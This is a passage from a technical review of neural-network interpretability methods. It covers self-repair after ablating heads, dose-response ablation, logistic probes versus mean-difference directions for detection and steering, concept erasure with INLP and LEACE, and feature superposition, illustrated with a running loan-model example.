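Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head has added and cancel less once that head is removed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the tested head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons compensated on different texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

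Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, in which many heads can perform the same task, but each does so only if no earlier head has. If the head that usually performs the task is missing, a later one performs it instead. As support, they report that the backup name movers copy names in ordinary text even without ablation. However, some basic kinds of head do not seem to have substitutes, which is evidence against this explanation.

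### The same ablation result from three mechanisms

A linear example shows how self-repair can appear when no other component has taken over the ablated component's role. Suppose a component c adds 10 to the logit, and a later part multiplies c by −0.4 and adds the result, −4, so the logit is 6. Setting c to zero removes both terms and lowers the logit by 6. The direct effect of c was 10, so Rushing and Nanda's measure counts the missing 4 as self-repair. But the later part's weight is still −0.4, and its output changed only because its input is now zero.

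Statisticians would call the later part a mediator, a variable through which some of an effect passes. The direct effect is 10, the indirect effect through the mediator is −4 and the total effect is 6. The proxy effect in the loan model arises differently, because it appears only when the lender refits the model. The equivalent for the network would be to remove c and retrain, which might change the weight of −0.4.

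The two cases are easy to confuse because their algebra is similar. A linear regression of the logit on c alone, run over many texts, would give a coefficient of 1 + (−0.4) × 1 = 0.6. This is the omitted-variable rule, β₁ + ρβ₂, with the slope of −0.4 in place of ρ. The coefficient is the total effect per unit of c because c causes the change in the mediator. In the loan data, debt and card use may be correlated for other reasons, in which case the same sum describes an association, not the result of any intervention.

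A later part could also be a real backup. The table compares the mediator with a backup that responds gradually and one that switches on only when c is missing.

| Situation | Counterweight: adds −0.4c | Gradual backup: adds 4 − 0.4c | Switching backup: adds 4 only if c is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit in the intact model, c = 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Logit after ablating c | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of the ablation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
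| Measured self-repair | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Logit after ablating the later part instead | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Logit with c at half strength | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Ablating c produces the same drop in the logit and the same self-repair in all three cases. Ablating the later part in the otherwise intact model identifies the counterweight, because the logit rises only in that case. The two backups can be told apart by reducing c in steps. A fixed negative coefficient describes both the counterweight and the gradual backup, but a description of the switching backup must specify the signal it responds to and the level at which it starts. Even the switching backup requires no change of weights, because a nonlinear unit can behave differently at different inputs, as the maximum of debt and card use does.

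### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of a component in this way in their preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, a coupling that exists before any ablation. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model had to say whether a statement was true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, and kept the pairs that the model judged correctly, between 478 and 598 per model.

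In each model they identified one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer. They then set the core's activation to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

where m is the midpoint of its activations on the two statements and Δ is the partner's activation minus its own. At a dose λ of 1 the activation is unchanged. At 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the partner. Any replacement value v corresponds to the dose λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, so the usual ablations are doses too, but the experimenter does not choose them. Two invented pairs illustrate this for the true statement, with a mean activation of 2.5 over all four statements.

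| Activation on the true statement | Activation on the false partner | Dose under zero ablation | Dose under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −4 | 1 |

On the second pair, mean ablation changes nothing, because the true statement already has the mean activation. Zero ablation pushes the activation far beyond what either statement produces. Averaging over such pairs mixes very different interventions, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. When Ahmad and colleagues applied mean ablation to two name movers in GPT-2 Small, the average dose was close to 0, but the dose fell outside −1 to 1 on 40% of the pairs for one head and 8% for the other.

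At each dose they measured how much a later direction contributed to the correct answer. A direction here is a fixed vector that a neuron, or part of a head or MLP, adds to the residual stream. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, with the partner's core shifted by the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the preference for the correct answer fell. Their law for the result is

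E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is the part of the contribution that depends on the core, and "own" is the part that does not. Directions with a negative slope are counterweights, and those with a positive slope are relays, which pass on the core's signal.

Ahmad and colleagues chose the later directions for their readable labels. Each one strongly raises or lowers the logits of words such as "true", "false" or "fake". The core could influence 81 of these directions. Of those, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays), seven had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold. The researchers say the ratio of counterweights to relays is specific to this selection, so it can't be used as an estimate for directions in general.

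The strongest counterweight is a neuron in the Qwen model. The table gives its contribution on true statements and the values calculated from the fitted line.

| Dose | Measured contribution | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −2.86 | −2.94 |
| −1 (partner's activation) | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| −3 | 2.93 | 1.71 |
| −5 | 3.95 | 4.03 |
| −7 | 4.08 | 6.35 |

Within the natural range, the neuron's opposition to the correct answer falls by about four-fifths, and the line fits this well. The neuron begins to support the correct answer only at doses beyond that range, where the response first exceeds the line and then levels off. Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1.

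A "counterweight" needs only a negative slope, so the term covers neurons of this kind and also directions that support the correct answer in the intact model and support it more when the core weakens. One direction in the Mistral model has an own part of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it is closer to the gradual backup in the earlier table. The law therefore does not show that backups are an illusion. It also leaves much of a typical contribution unexplained. Among the 47 directions for which Ahmad and colleagues could calculate it, the core's median share of the intact contribution was 39%.

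### How strong the evidence for the law is

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the contributions at doses 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these held-out doses, depending on the model, and the median error was at most 9% of a direction's range. Because the held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, this shows that the response is smooth but does not establish that it is linear. A quadratic curve through the same three doses had about one-sixth of the line's squared error, measured in units of the sampling error. The curvature is real but small, and including it hardly changes the slopes.

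The smooth response is evidence against a switch that flips at the same dose on every statement. It is weaker evidence against switches on individual statements, because each measurement averages hundreds of pairs. If a neuron switched abruptly on every statement, but at doses spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average would be a straight line. Plotting a separate curve for each pair would help settle this.

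Normalisation explains very little of these results. It multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it cannot turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one. For one strong counterweight in each of three models, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution. Rushing and Nanda's much higher figure is compatible with this, because deletion usually shortens the residual stream, whereas a swap replaces the core's activation with one of similar or larger size and so need not shorten it. Ahmad and colleagues say their bound does not apply to deletion.

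Two further results suggest that the coupling comes from the trained weights rather than the intervention. The same neurons responded in the models before instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The slope also tended to be steeper where the core's output vector was better aligned with the later direction's input weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But this alignment predicted the direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it is not specific evidence for a response to ablation.

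The results above all come from one true/false task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the method on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. They used two name movers as the core, along with the heads that Wang and colleagues had listed and one that other researchers had described. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. Five of the seven were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a negative name mover that earlier work had found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict.

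This supports the view that most of the response comes from a counterweight, although the classification of the weaker heads is fragile. Leaving out the intact model's measurements removes two of the ten heads from the list of those with reliable slopes and adds one that the core cannot influence. These tests do not establish that self-repair has a single explanation, since nobody has yet measured doses on the varied text where Rushing and Nanda found the response irregular.

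### Joint ablation and patching in both directions

Ablating one component can miss a mechanism entirely if another component does the same job. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, as with the OR function, an automated search that keeps only components with large individual effects would discard both. Rushing and Nanda consider this a limited problem for finding circuits in practice, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out when other components partly compensate for their removal. They add that components near the cut-off may be wrongly kept or discarded.

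In the earlier example, joint ablation also shows how much the later part contributes once c is removed. With the counterweight, removing c causes a drop of 6, and so does removing both parts. With either backup, removing c causes a drop of 6 and removing both causes a drop of 10, so the backup was supplying the extra 4. Ahmad and colleagues cite work by Gong and colleagues that searches for backups this way, looking for components whose ablation does more damage once the main ones are gone.

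Ahmad and colleagues found something similar in the three models with two core neurons. Changing both neurons together affected the later directions more than changing either alone, and at low doses the effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. They attribute the excess to the signal that the second core neuron still carries when only the first is held. In a strictly linear network, that signal alone could not explain the excess, because the sum already counts each neuron's signal once. The later core neuron would also have to act as a counterweight, strengthening its signal when the earlier one weakens. If it does not, the excess suggests an interaction.

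Holding an intermediate component fixed can reveal a hidden path. One of the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small did not follow the dose law. Its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it received most of the core's signal through the other negative name mover. When they set that other head to its partner's value along with the core, the curve became a straight line and its slope changed from −0.07 to −0.27. Testing all pairs of heads for such effects quickly becomes compute-intensive, since GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and larger models have many more.

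Patching in both directions is a check that requires less computation. The researcher runs the model on a clean text and on a corrupted one with a different correct answer. Replacing an activation in the clean run with its counterpart from the corrupted run tests whether the component is necessary. Replacing an activation in the corrupted run with its counterpart from the clean run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one fully restores the answer. If the answer needs both heads, as in the AND function, corrupting one destroys the answer and restoring one has no effect.

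In a linear network, the two tests give changes of the same size because a component's contribution does not depend on the state of the others. For two components, the difference between the two changes is their interaction, which is −1 for OR and 1 for AND. Ahmad and colleagues cite Vaidyanathan and colleagues for evidence that such interactions occur in practice. On indirect object identification, the interaction terms grew in proportion to the distance between the original activation and its replacement.

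Both tests depend on a suitable corrupted text. For indirect objects, a researcher can swap the names and keep every other word. Li and Janson point out that many language model behaviours have no obvious corrupted text of this kind, and that the activation from a closely matched text may still contain some of the relevant information it is supposed to lack.

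## Logistic probes on network activations

Ablating a component shows how much the output depends on it, but not what its activations represent. To study what they represent, researchers often train a probe, a logistic regression that uses the activations to predict a concept, such as whether a statement is true. A probe's features are often thousands of correlated activations, so the problem of dividing credit between correlated predictors applies to probes too.

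To train a probe, a researcher collects texts labelled for the concept, runs each through the network and records the activations at one layer and position. The researcher then fits a logistic regression to predict the label from these activations, keeping the network's weights fixed. The probe has one coefficient per activation, so its coefficients define a direction in activation space. Researchers use such directions to detect the concept in new texts, to steer the network by adding the direction to its activations, and to erase the concept.

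### Probe weights and mean differences

There is a simpler way to find a direction: average the activations for texts with the concept, do the same for texts without it, and subtract. If the two averages are μ₁ and μ₀, this gives the mean difference, μ₁ − μ₀. Suppose that the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ. The logit is then linear in the activations, and its coefficients are

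w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

With unlimited data, logistic regression finds exactly these weights. For other distributions, they are an approximation. If the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance within each class, w points in the same direction as the difference between the class means.

When features are correlated, the mean difference and the probe weights can point in very different directions. In the earlier suppressor example, the class changes only x₁, so the mean difference is (2, 0), while the logistic weights are (6.94, −7.03), about 45 degrees away. The mean difference points along the pattern in Haufe's sense, and the probe weights also cancel noise.

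An L2 penalty moves the probe towards the mean difference. For normal classes, the score equations give the direction (Σ + κI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where I is the identity matrix and κ grows with the penalty. In the suppressor example, the angle between the probe and the mean difference falls from 45 degrees without a penalty to 27 at κ = 0.5 and 5 at κ = 5. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) states the result for w without a penalty, but its printed theorem fixes the length of the weights at 1. That constraint acts like a penalty, so the theorem holds only if the constraint is removed.

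For detection, the probe weights are better than the mean difference as long as the correlations stay the same. In the suppressor example, the probe misclassifies 3% of cases and the mean difference 13%. If the two noise terms are uncorrelated in new data, the probe's error rate rises to 19%, while that of the mean difference stays at 13%. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the Σ⁻¹ correction only when the test data come from the same source as the training data. On new kinds of statements, uncorrected mean differences classified about as well as logistic probes in their two larger models, but worse in the smallest.

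*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a related direction, obtained by regressing the activations on whether a statement is true and whether it contains a negation. This direction separated true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B even when the prompt told the model to deceive. A random true statement scored higher than a random false one 98% of the time.

### Steering with each direction

Marks and Tegmark also made the best-known comparison of the two directions for steering. They trained probes on simple statements, such as claims that a city is in a certain country, using two LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They then asked the models to label statements about the meaning of Spanish words TRUE or FALSE. They added the direction being tested to the activations near the end of each false statement and subtracted it for each true one.

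In the table, 0 means that the intervention had no effect, and 1 means that it made the model treat false statements as true with as much confidence as it had in true statements, or the reverse.

| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic weights | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
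| Cities and their negations | Logistic weights | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic weights | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons across all the probes trained on true and false statements, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap in effect was large in the smaller model and mostly small in the larger one. *MURANO* (2026), which introduces software for such experiments, repeated the intervention with the mean difference trained on cities and their negations and obtained 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97.

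Part of the gap may come from the size of the step. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own measure, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. The mean-difference step is the full difference between the two averages, while the logistic step is only the projection of that difference onto the logistic weights, which is shorter whenever the directions differ. In the suppressor example, the mean-difference step is (2, 0) and the logistic step is (0.99, −1.00). If the later layers weighted the activations as the probe does, both steps would have the same effect. If they used only x₁, the logistic step would have half the effect. The results for the smaller model therefore suggest that its later layers do not weight activations as the probe does, but a logistic step as long as the mean-difference step might have had a larger effect.

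The probes in the last two rows learned to distinguish likely from unlikely text and were often poor at detecting truth, yet their mean difference steered the smaller model's answers about truth rather well. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the steering may have worked because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 for the Spanish statements. Successful steering therefore does not establish which of two correlated concepts a direction represents.

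Adding negated statements to the training data weakens this kind of correlation, because "The city of Paris is not in France" has a likely ending but is false. Adding them improved steering for the city probes. For statements about numbers, the equivalent change was to add "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones. This lowered the mean difference's effect in the smaller model from 0.71 to 0.26, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

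### Concept activation vectors

Image researchers call these directions concept activation vectors. They usually use a linear classifier's weights as the direction and measure a network's sensitivity to the concept by how quickly its output changes along that direction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared such weights with mean differences. In a two-dimensional example, the concept's direction was at right angles to the model's weights, so the true sensitivity was zero. The mean difference gave zero regardless of the orientation of the unrelated noise, but the sensitivity computed from classifier weights changed as the noise rotated.

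They also used directions to make networks unlearn shortcuts. In one task, they added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin image collection, and in another, they brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in a single age group. They then trained the networks further, penalizing sensitivity to the shortcut's direction. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small image network.

| Direction penalised | Skin, clean images | Skin, timestamp on every image | X-rays, clean images | X-rays, all brightened |
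|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 54% | 76% | 48% |
| Logistic weights | 83% | 60% | 73% | 74% |
| Mean difference | 76% | 73% | 75% | 67% |

The mean difference was much better at removing the timestamp shortcut, but it lowered accuracy on clean skin images by eight points, and the logistic weights were better for the X-rays. In another network, EfficientNet-B0, the mean difference did better on both altered test sets. Pahde and colleagues found that classifier weights were better at detecting the concept in images, and recommend them for that purpose.

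### Why unpenalised probes steer badly

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied linear regression probes for continuous quantities, but the explanation also applies to logistic probes. They express the activations in terms of principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The weight on each component is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

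where λ is the strength of the L2 penalty and n is the number of texts. Suppose that a useful component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a standardised target. Its unpenalised weight is 0.5. Another component has a variance of only 0.0001 and no real relation to the target. With 8,000 texts, chance alone typically gives it a covariance of about 0.0001 and therefore a weight of about 1.1, more than twice that of the useful component. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.001.

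One experiment used Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. Probes were trained to predict the year of birth. One person's activation along the probe's direction was then replaced with another's to see whether the predicted decade moved to that of the other person. Without an intervention, the mean squared error was 13.7. Using the unpenalised probe's direction left it at 13.7, using a ridge probe's direction lowered it to 7.1, and using a direction optimised for the intervention itself lowered it to 6.4.

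The unpenalised probe predicted the birth years with an error of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the ridge probe, but Emneby and colleagues measured both errors on the training data. With 4,096 coefficients and 8,000 cases, the usual correction for overfitting gives the unpenalised probe an error of around 0.28 on new names, so its apparent advantage may be an artefact of overfitting.

Their other result came from a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. They used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error and overfitting cannot explain the result. The unpenalised probe was again more accurate than the ridge probe, but its directions were almost at right angles to those optimised for intervention, and it steered about a hundred times worse. The network's activations therefore contained real information along directions whose natural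 variation hardly affected its output.

These results favour the mean difference, or a penalised probe, when the correlated activity is noise, but they do not apply when it represents a second concept. Suppose that a network stores debt and card use as two activations with a correlation of 0.8, and a researcher wants a direction for above-average debt. The probe weights are proportional to (1, 0), and the mean difference is proportional to (1, 0.8), because people with high debt usually have high card use too. Adding the mean difference to the activations changes both concepts, whereas adding the probe weights changes only debt. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research.

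### Erasing a concept

A researcher can also remove a direction to test whether the network needs the concept or to stop the network from using it. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, removes the component of each activation vector along the probe's weights, and repeats both steps on what remains until probes no longer predict the concept.

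Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found an exact condition for success: no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. A linear score then has the same average in each class, so for the usual convex losses, varying the score around that average cannot help. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

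new x = x − (μ₁ − μ₀) × wᵀ(x − m) / wᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀)

where m is the overall mean and wᵀ(x − m) is the weighted sum of the centred activations. LEACE thus uses the probe weights to measure how much of the concept is present and subtracts that amount along the mean difference. The table applies three methods to the suppressor example.

| Method | New values of x₁ and x₂ | Mean squared change | Errors of a new linear probe |
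|---|---|---|---|
| One step of INLP | 0.51x₁ + 0.50x₂ and 0.50x₁ + 0.49x₂ | 0.64 | 25% |
| Projection along the mean difference | 0 and x₂ | 1.80 | 50% |
| LEACE | 1.01x₂ and x₂ | 1.29 | 50% |

One step of INLP leaves much of the class information because it removes the wrong direction. Projecting out x₁ removes all the class information but also deletes the noise in x₁, which is unrelated to the class. LEACE replaces x₁ with the best estimate of its noise.

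INLP often needs many steps. To remove part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model, Belrose and colleagues ran 20 steps, which removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the information. LEACE erased it by removing 17 dimensions. The two methods also gave different results for where the model relies on parts of speech, since INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

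They then used LEACE to erase parts of speech from every layer of larger models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A similar method that does not adjust for correlated activations raised it to 3.24, which would have made the concept look more than twice as important. Erasing random directions had no effect. LEACE may still do unrelated damage. It raised the error of Pythia 6.9B to 3.57, whereas a predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.66.

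### Dropping a column and erasing a concept

Refitting a logistic regression without a predictor removes only that predictor's column of data, while LEACE removes everything linearly related to a concept from all the activations. Let a and b be activations representing debt and card use, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. Dropping a leaves b unchanged, and b then serves as a proxy for a. LEACE, which also works for a continuous concept under squared error, sets a to zero and replaces b with b − 0.8a, leaving 36% of b's variance. The table compares the two methods for the loan logit, a + 0.5b.

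| | Dropping column a | Erasing concept a with LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| What remains | b | b − 0.8a |
| Share of a's variance that a linear model can recover | 64% | 0% |
| Logit at a = b = 1, without refitting | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Coefficient of what remains, after refitting | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy after refitting | 70% | 54% |

After erasure, the remainder is uncorrelated with a, so there is no proxy effect, and attenuation alone lowers the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.39. Erasure therefore shows how well the lender could do without everything linearly correlated with debt, not just the debt figure.

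Real erasure does not eliminate every kind of proxy. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then predicted professions from the edited representations. They measured bias as the gap between men and women in the share of people whose profession the classifier identified correctly. With the original classifier, erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. After they refitted the classifier, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE equalises the average representations of men and women overall, but the averages can still differ within a profession.

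### Removing the wrong concept

Erasure causes a more serious problem when a probe's direction mixes two concepts. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when one concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. (This is a different Kumar from the critic of Shapley values.)

Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest cases. On perfectly separable data, unpenalised logistic regression approaches the same direction if training continues long enough. Suppose the activations hold gender and profession as separate numbers, with cases at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1), gender first. A probe that uses only gender classifies everyone correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both numbers equally also classifies everyone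 correctly, but its margin is 1.41, so training moves towards it. Removing that probe's direction from the activations leaves a mixture of gender and profession.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that they had trained not to use a particular concept, so removing that concept should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever the contradiction and negation labels were correlated in the data for INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. On two tasks with tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy ended below 60%.

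Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, seven steps left the classifier more dependent on the unwanted concept than before. This counts against amnesic probing, which treats a drop in performance after removing a concept as evidence that the model used it.

LEACE partly responds to this criticism. Belrose and colleagues cite the unnecessary damage that Kumar and colleagues found, and their method avoids the repeated projections that cause much of it. But erasing one concept with LEACE still removes information it shares with others. If the loan logit depends only on card use, the model's accuracy is about 68%. Erasing debt reduces this to about 60%, so amnesic probing would still wrongly suggest that the model uses debt.

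He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that no method can avoid the conflict entirely. Their main example is a hospital that shares the numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Suppose that erasure makes the average representation independent of the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Let β be the share of tube patients with a collapsed lung minus that share among the others. Then

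difference between tube groups = β × difference between diagnoses

If β is not zero, an eraser that equalises the tube groups' averages overall must either leave the tube linearly detectable among patients with the same diagnosis or also equalise the averages for the two diagnoses. Equalising the diagnosis averages destroys the linear information about the diagnosis.

One proposed version of LEACE removes differences only within each diagnosis. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear models had lost under LEACE, and left a similar amount of tube information within each diagnosis. However, an observer can still guess the tube from the diagnosis. In the two-feature example, this version would keep b and replace a with 0.8b, which leaves exactly the same information as dropping column a, so conditional erasure brings back the proxy. Another method, SPLINCE, equalises the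 overall averages but preserves the covariance with the task, so by the same proof it cannot also equalise the averages within each diagnosis.

### What a probe can read and what the network uses

A probe can succeed on a concept the network never computed if the activations contain a correlated feature. If they contain card use but not debt, a linear probe for debt still recovers 64% of its variance. When two yes-or-no labels agree in 80% of cases, a probe that uses only one of them predicts the other with 80% accuracy. Kumar and colleagues point out that a probe would still perform better than chance after the concept's own features had been perfectly removed, so such a result does not prove that removal failed.

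Kumar and colleagues suggest comparing cases where the two labels combine as usual with cases where they do not. If a probe for negation relies on contradiction, it will do worse on contradictions without negation words. This tests which feature the probe relies on, but a separate experiment is needed to test whether the network uses that feature. In BERT, for example, probes detect parts of speech best in the earlier layers, but erasing that information with LEACE did the most damage at layer 11.

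Steering tests more directly whether a network uses a direction, but the result depends on the step size. In the Llama experiment, activations varied along the unpenalised direction with a standard deviation of only about 0.14, and exchanging values between people moved them by similarly small amounts. These exchanges failed to change the predicted decade, which shows that the natural variation along this direction does not affect the prediction. A much larger push in the same direction might change the prediction, but it would produce activations that no prompt produces.

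## Features stored in overlapping directions

In a logistic regression, debt and card use are separate columns, so they can overlap only by being correlated in the data. In a neural network, two features can also overlap because their directions in activation space are not at right angles. Removing one feature's direction then removes part of the other feature, even if the two are independent in the data.

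### Overlap without correlation

Let a network store feature a along direction u and feature b along direction v, so that its activations are

h = au + bv

Both directions have length 1, and their dot product, the cosine of the angle between them, is 0.6. A later unit that reads along v computes the dot product of h and v, which is 0.6a + b. To ablate u, a researcher usually projects it out by subtracting the part of h that lies along u. This leaves b(v − 0.6u), and the same unit then computes 0.64b.

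| Operation | Reading along v | Value at a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6a + b | 1.6 |
| Setting feature a to 0 | b | 1 |
| Projecting out direction u | 0.64b | 0.64 |

When the reading falls from 1.6 to 0.64, 0.6 of the 0.96 drop comes from feature a and 0.36 from b, though a researcher might credit the whole drop to a. The loss of 36% of b's reading does not depend on the correlation between a and b. In the loan model, by contrast, setting debt to zero removes only β₁x₁.

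Projecting out u preserves the information about b. A probe refitted to the ablated activations would recover b exactly, with a coefficient about 1.56 times as large, but the rest of the network keeps its old weights. The damage depends on how later layers read the activations. A unit that reads along v − 0.6u, which is at right angles to u, would not be affected. The concept erasure method LEACE avoids the damage in this example because it measures a in a way that ignores b.

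Overlapping directions can also make independent features look correlated. If a and b are independent with variance 1, the readings along u and v are a + 0.6b and 0.6a + b, which have a correlation of 0.88. If the features themselves had a correlation of −0.88, the two readings would be uncorrelated. The correlation between readings therefore isn't enough to determine whether the features occur together or their directions overlap.

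### Superposition

A network that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers, then reconstruct it with a ReLU. With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, the arrangement depended on how often the features were zero. When they were rarely zero, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

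A network can store two rarely active features in one dimension by giving them opposite directions. If x₁ and x₂ are never negative, it can store both as one number, h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) returns x₁ whenever x₂ is zero, and ReLU(−h) returns x₂ whenever x₁ is zero. The reconstruction fails only when both features are active, which happens on average once in 400 inputs if each is independently active 5% of the time.

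Two features stored in overlapping directions interfere only when they occur together, so how often they interfere depends on how often that happens. Correlation in the data therefore affects which directions overlap, as Elhage and colleagues found in toy models.

| Features | Dimensions | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs, whose members are never active together | 2 | Members of a pair point in opposite directions |
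| Two pairs, whose members are always active together | 2 | Members of a pair are at right angles |
| Three pairs, whose members are always active together | 2 | Members of a pair lie side by side |
| Two sets of ten, active together within each set | 10 | Nearly at right angles within each set |

A network can also merge two correlated features a and b, storing only their scaled sum, (a + b)/√2, and discarding their difference. In the experiment with three pairs, no pair merged when the features were active at most 5% of the time, and all three merged when they were active between 25% and 50% of the time. For debt and card use at a correlation of 0.8, the sum retains 90% of the total variance. After merging, neither feature has its own direction, so ablating a direction cannot remove debt and leave card use. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their results carry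 over to real networks.

### When interference helps

Elhage and colleagues mostly treat interference as noise that the ReLU must filter out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that it can also improve the reconstruction when features are correlated. If a network stores only the sum of debt (a) and card use (b), its best estimate of debt is (a + b)/2. The interference term b/2 helps because card use is correlated with debt. Adding b/2 to a/2 lowers the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.1.

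They tested this on real text with a network that compresses a list of the words in a passage. The list covered the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Because the inputs were words, the researchers knew the true features, unlike in a language model. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the list. But in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction. Overall, the network explained more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" was present.

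This resembles a proxy effect within the representation, because part of the evidence for "Beatles" comes from the band members' surnames. Removing those surnames from the input would weaken the network's representation of "Beatles" even if the word itself remained.

The number of available dimensions explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about whether correlated features end up at right angles or close together. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 features whose correlations form a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 they were at right angles. Weight decay also favors arrangements that exploit correlation, because they need smaller weights. In Elhage and colleagues' data, correlated features were active at the same time but took unrelated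 values, so each predicted the other less well.

Correlation also makes the arrangement of feature directions more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten models for each of several patterns of correlation and measured how strongly the angles between feature directions correlated from one model to another. For six classes in two dimensions, this correlation between models was 0.18 without correlation in the data, 0.47 with correlated pairs and 0.92 with correlations across all the classes. Correlated predictors have nearly the opposite effect on a regression, where they make the split of weight between features less certain. A feature may therefore have similar neighbours in activation space across training runs even if later layers weight those neighbours differently.

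### Sparse autoencoders and absorption

If features outnumber neurons, a researcher cannot find them by examining neurons one at a time. A probe requires labels for each concept, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be used to search for features without labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder gives each latent a direction and reconstructs the original vector as the sum of these directions, weighted by the latents. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error while limiting how many latents are active, either with a penalty or by keeping only the largest.

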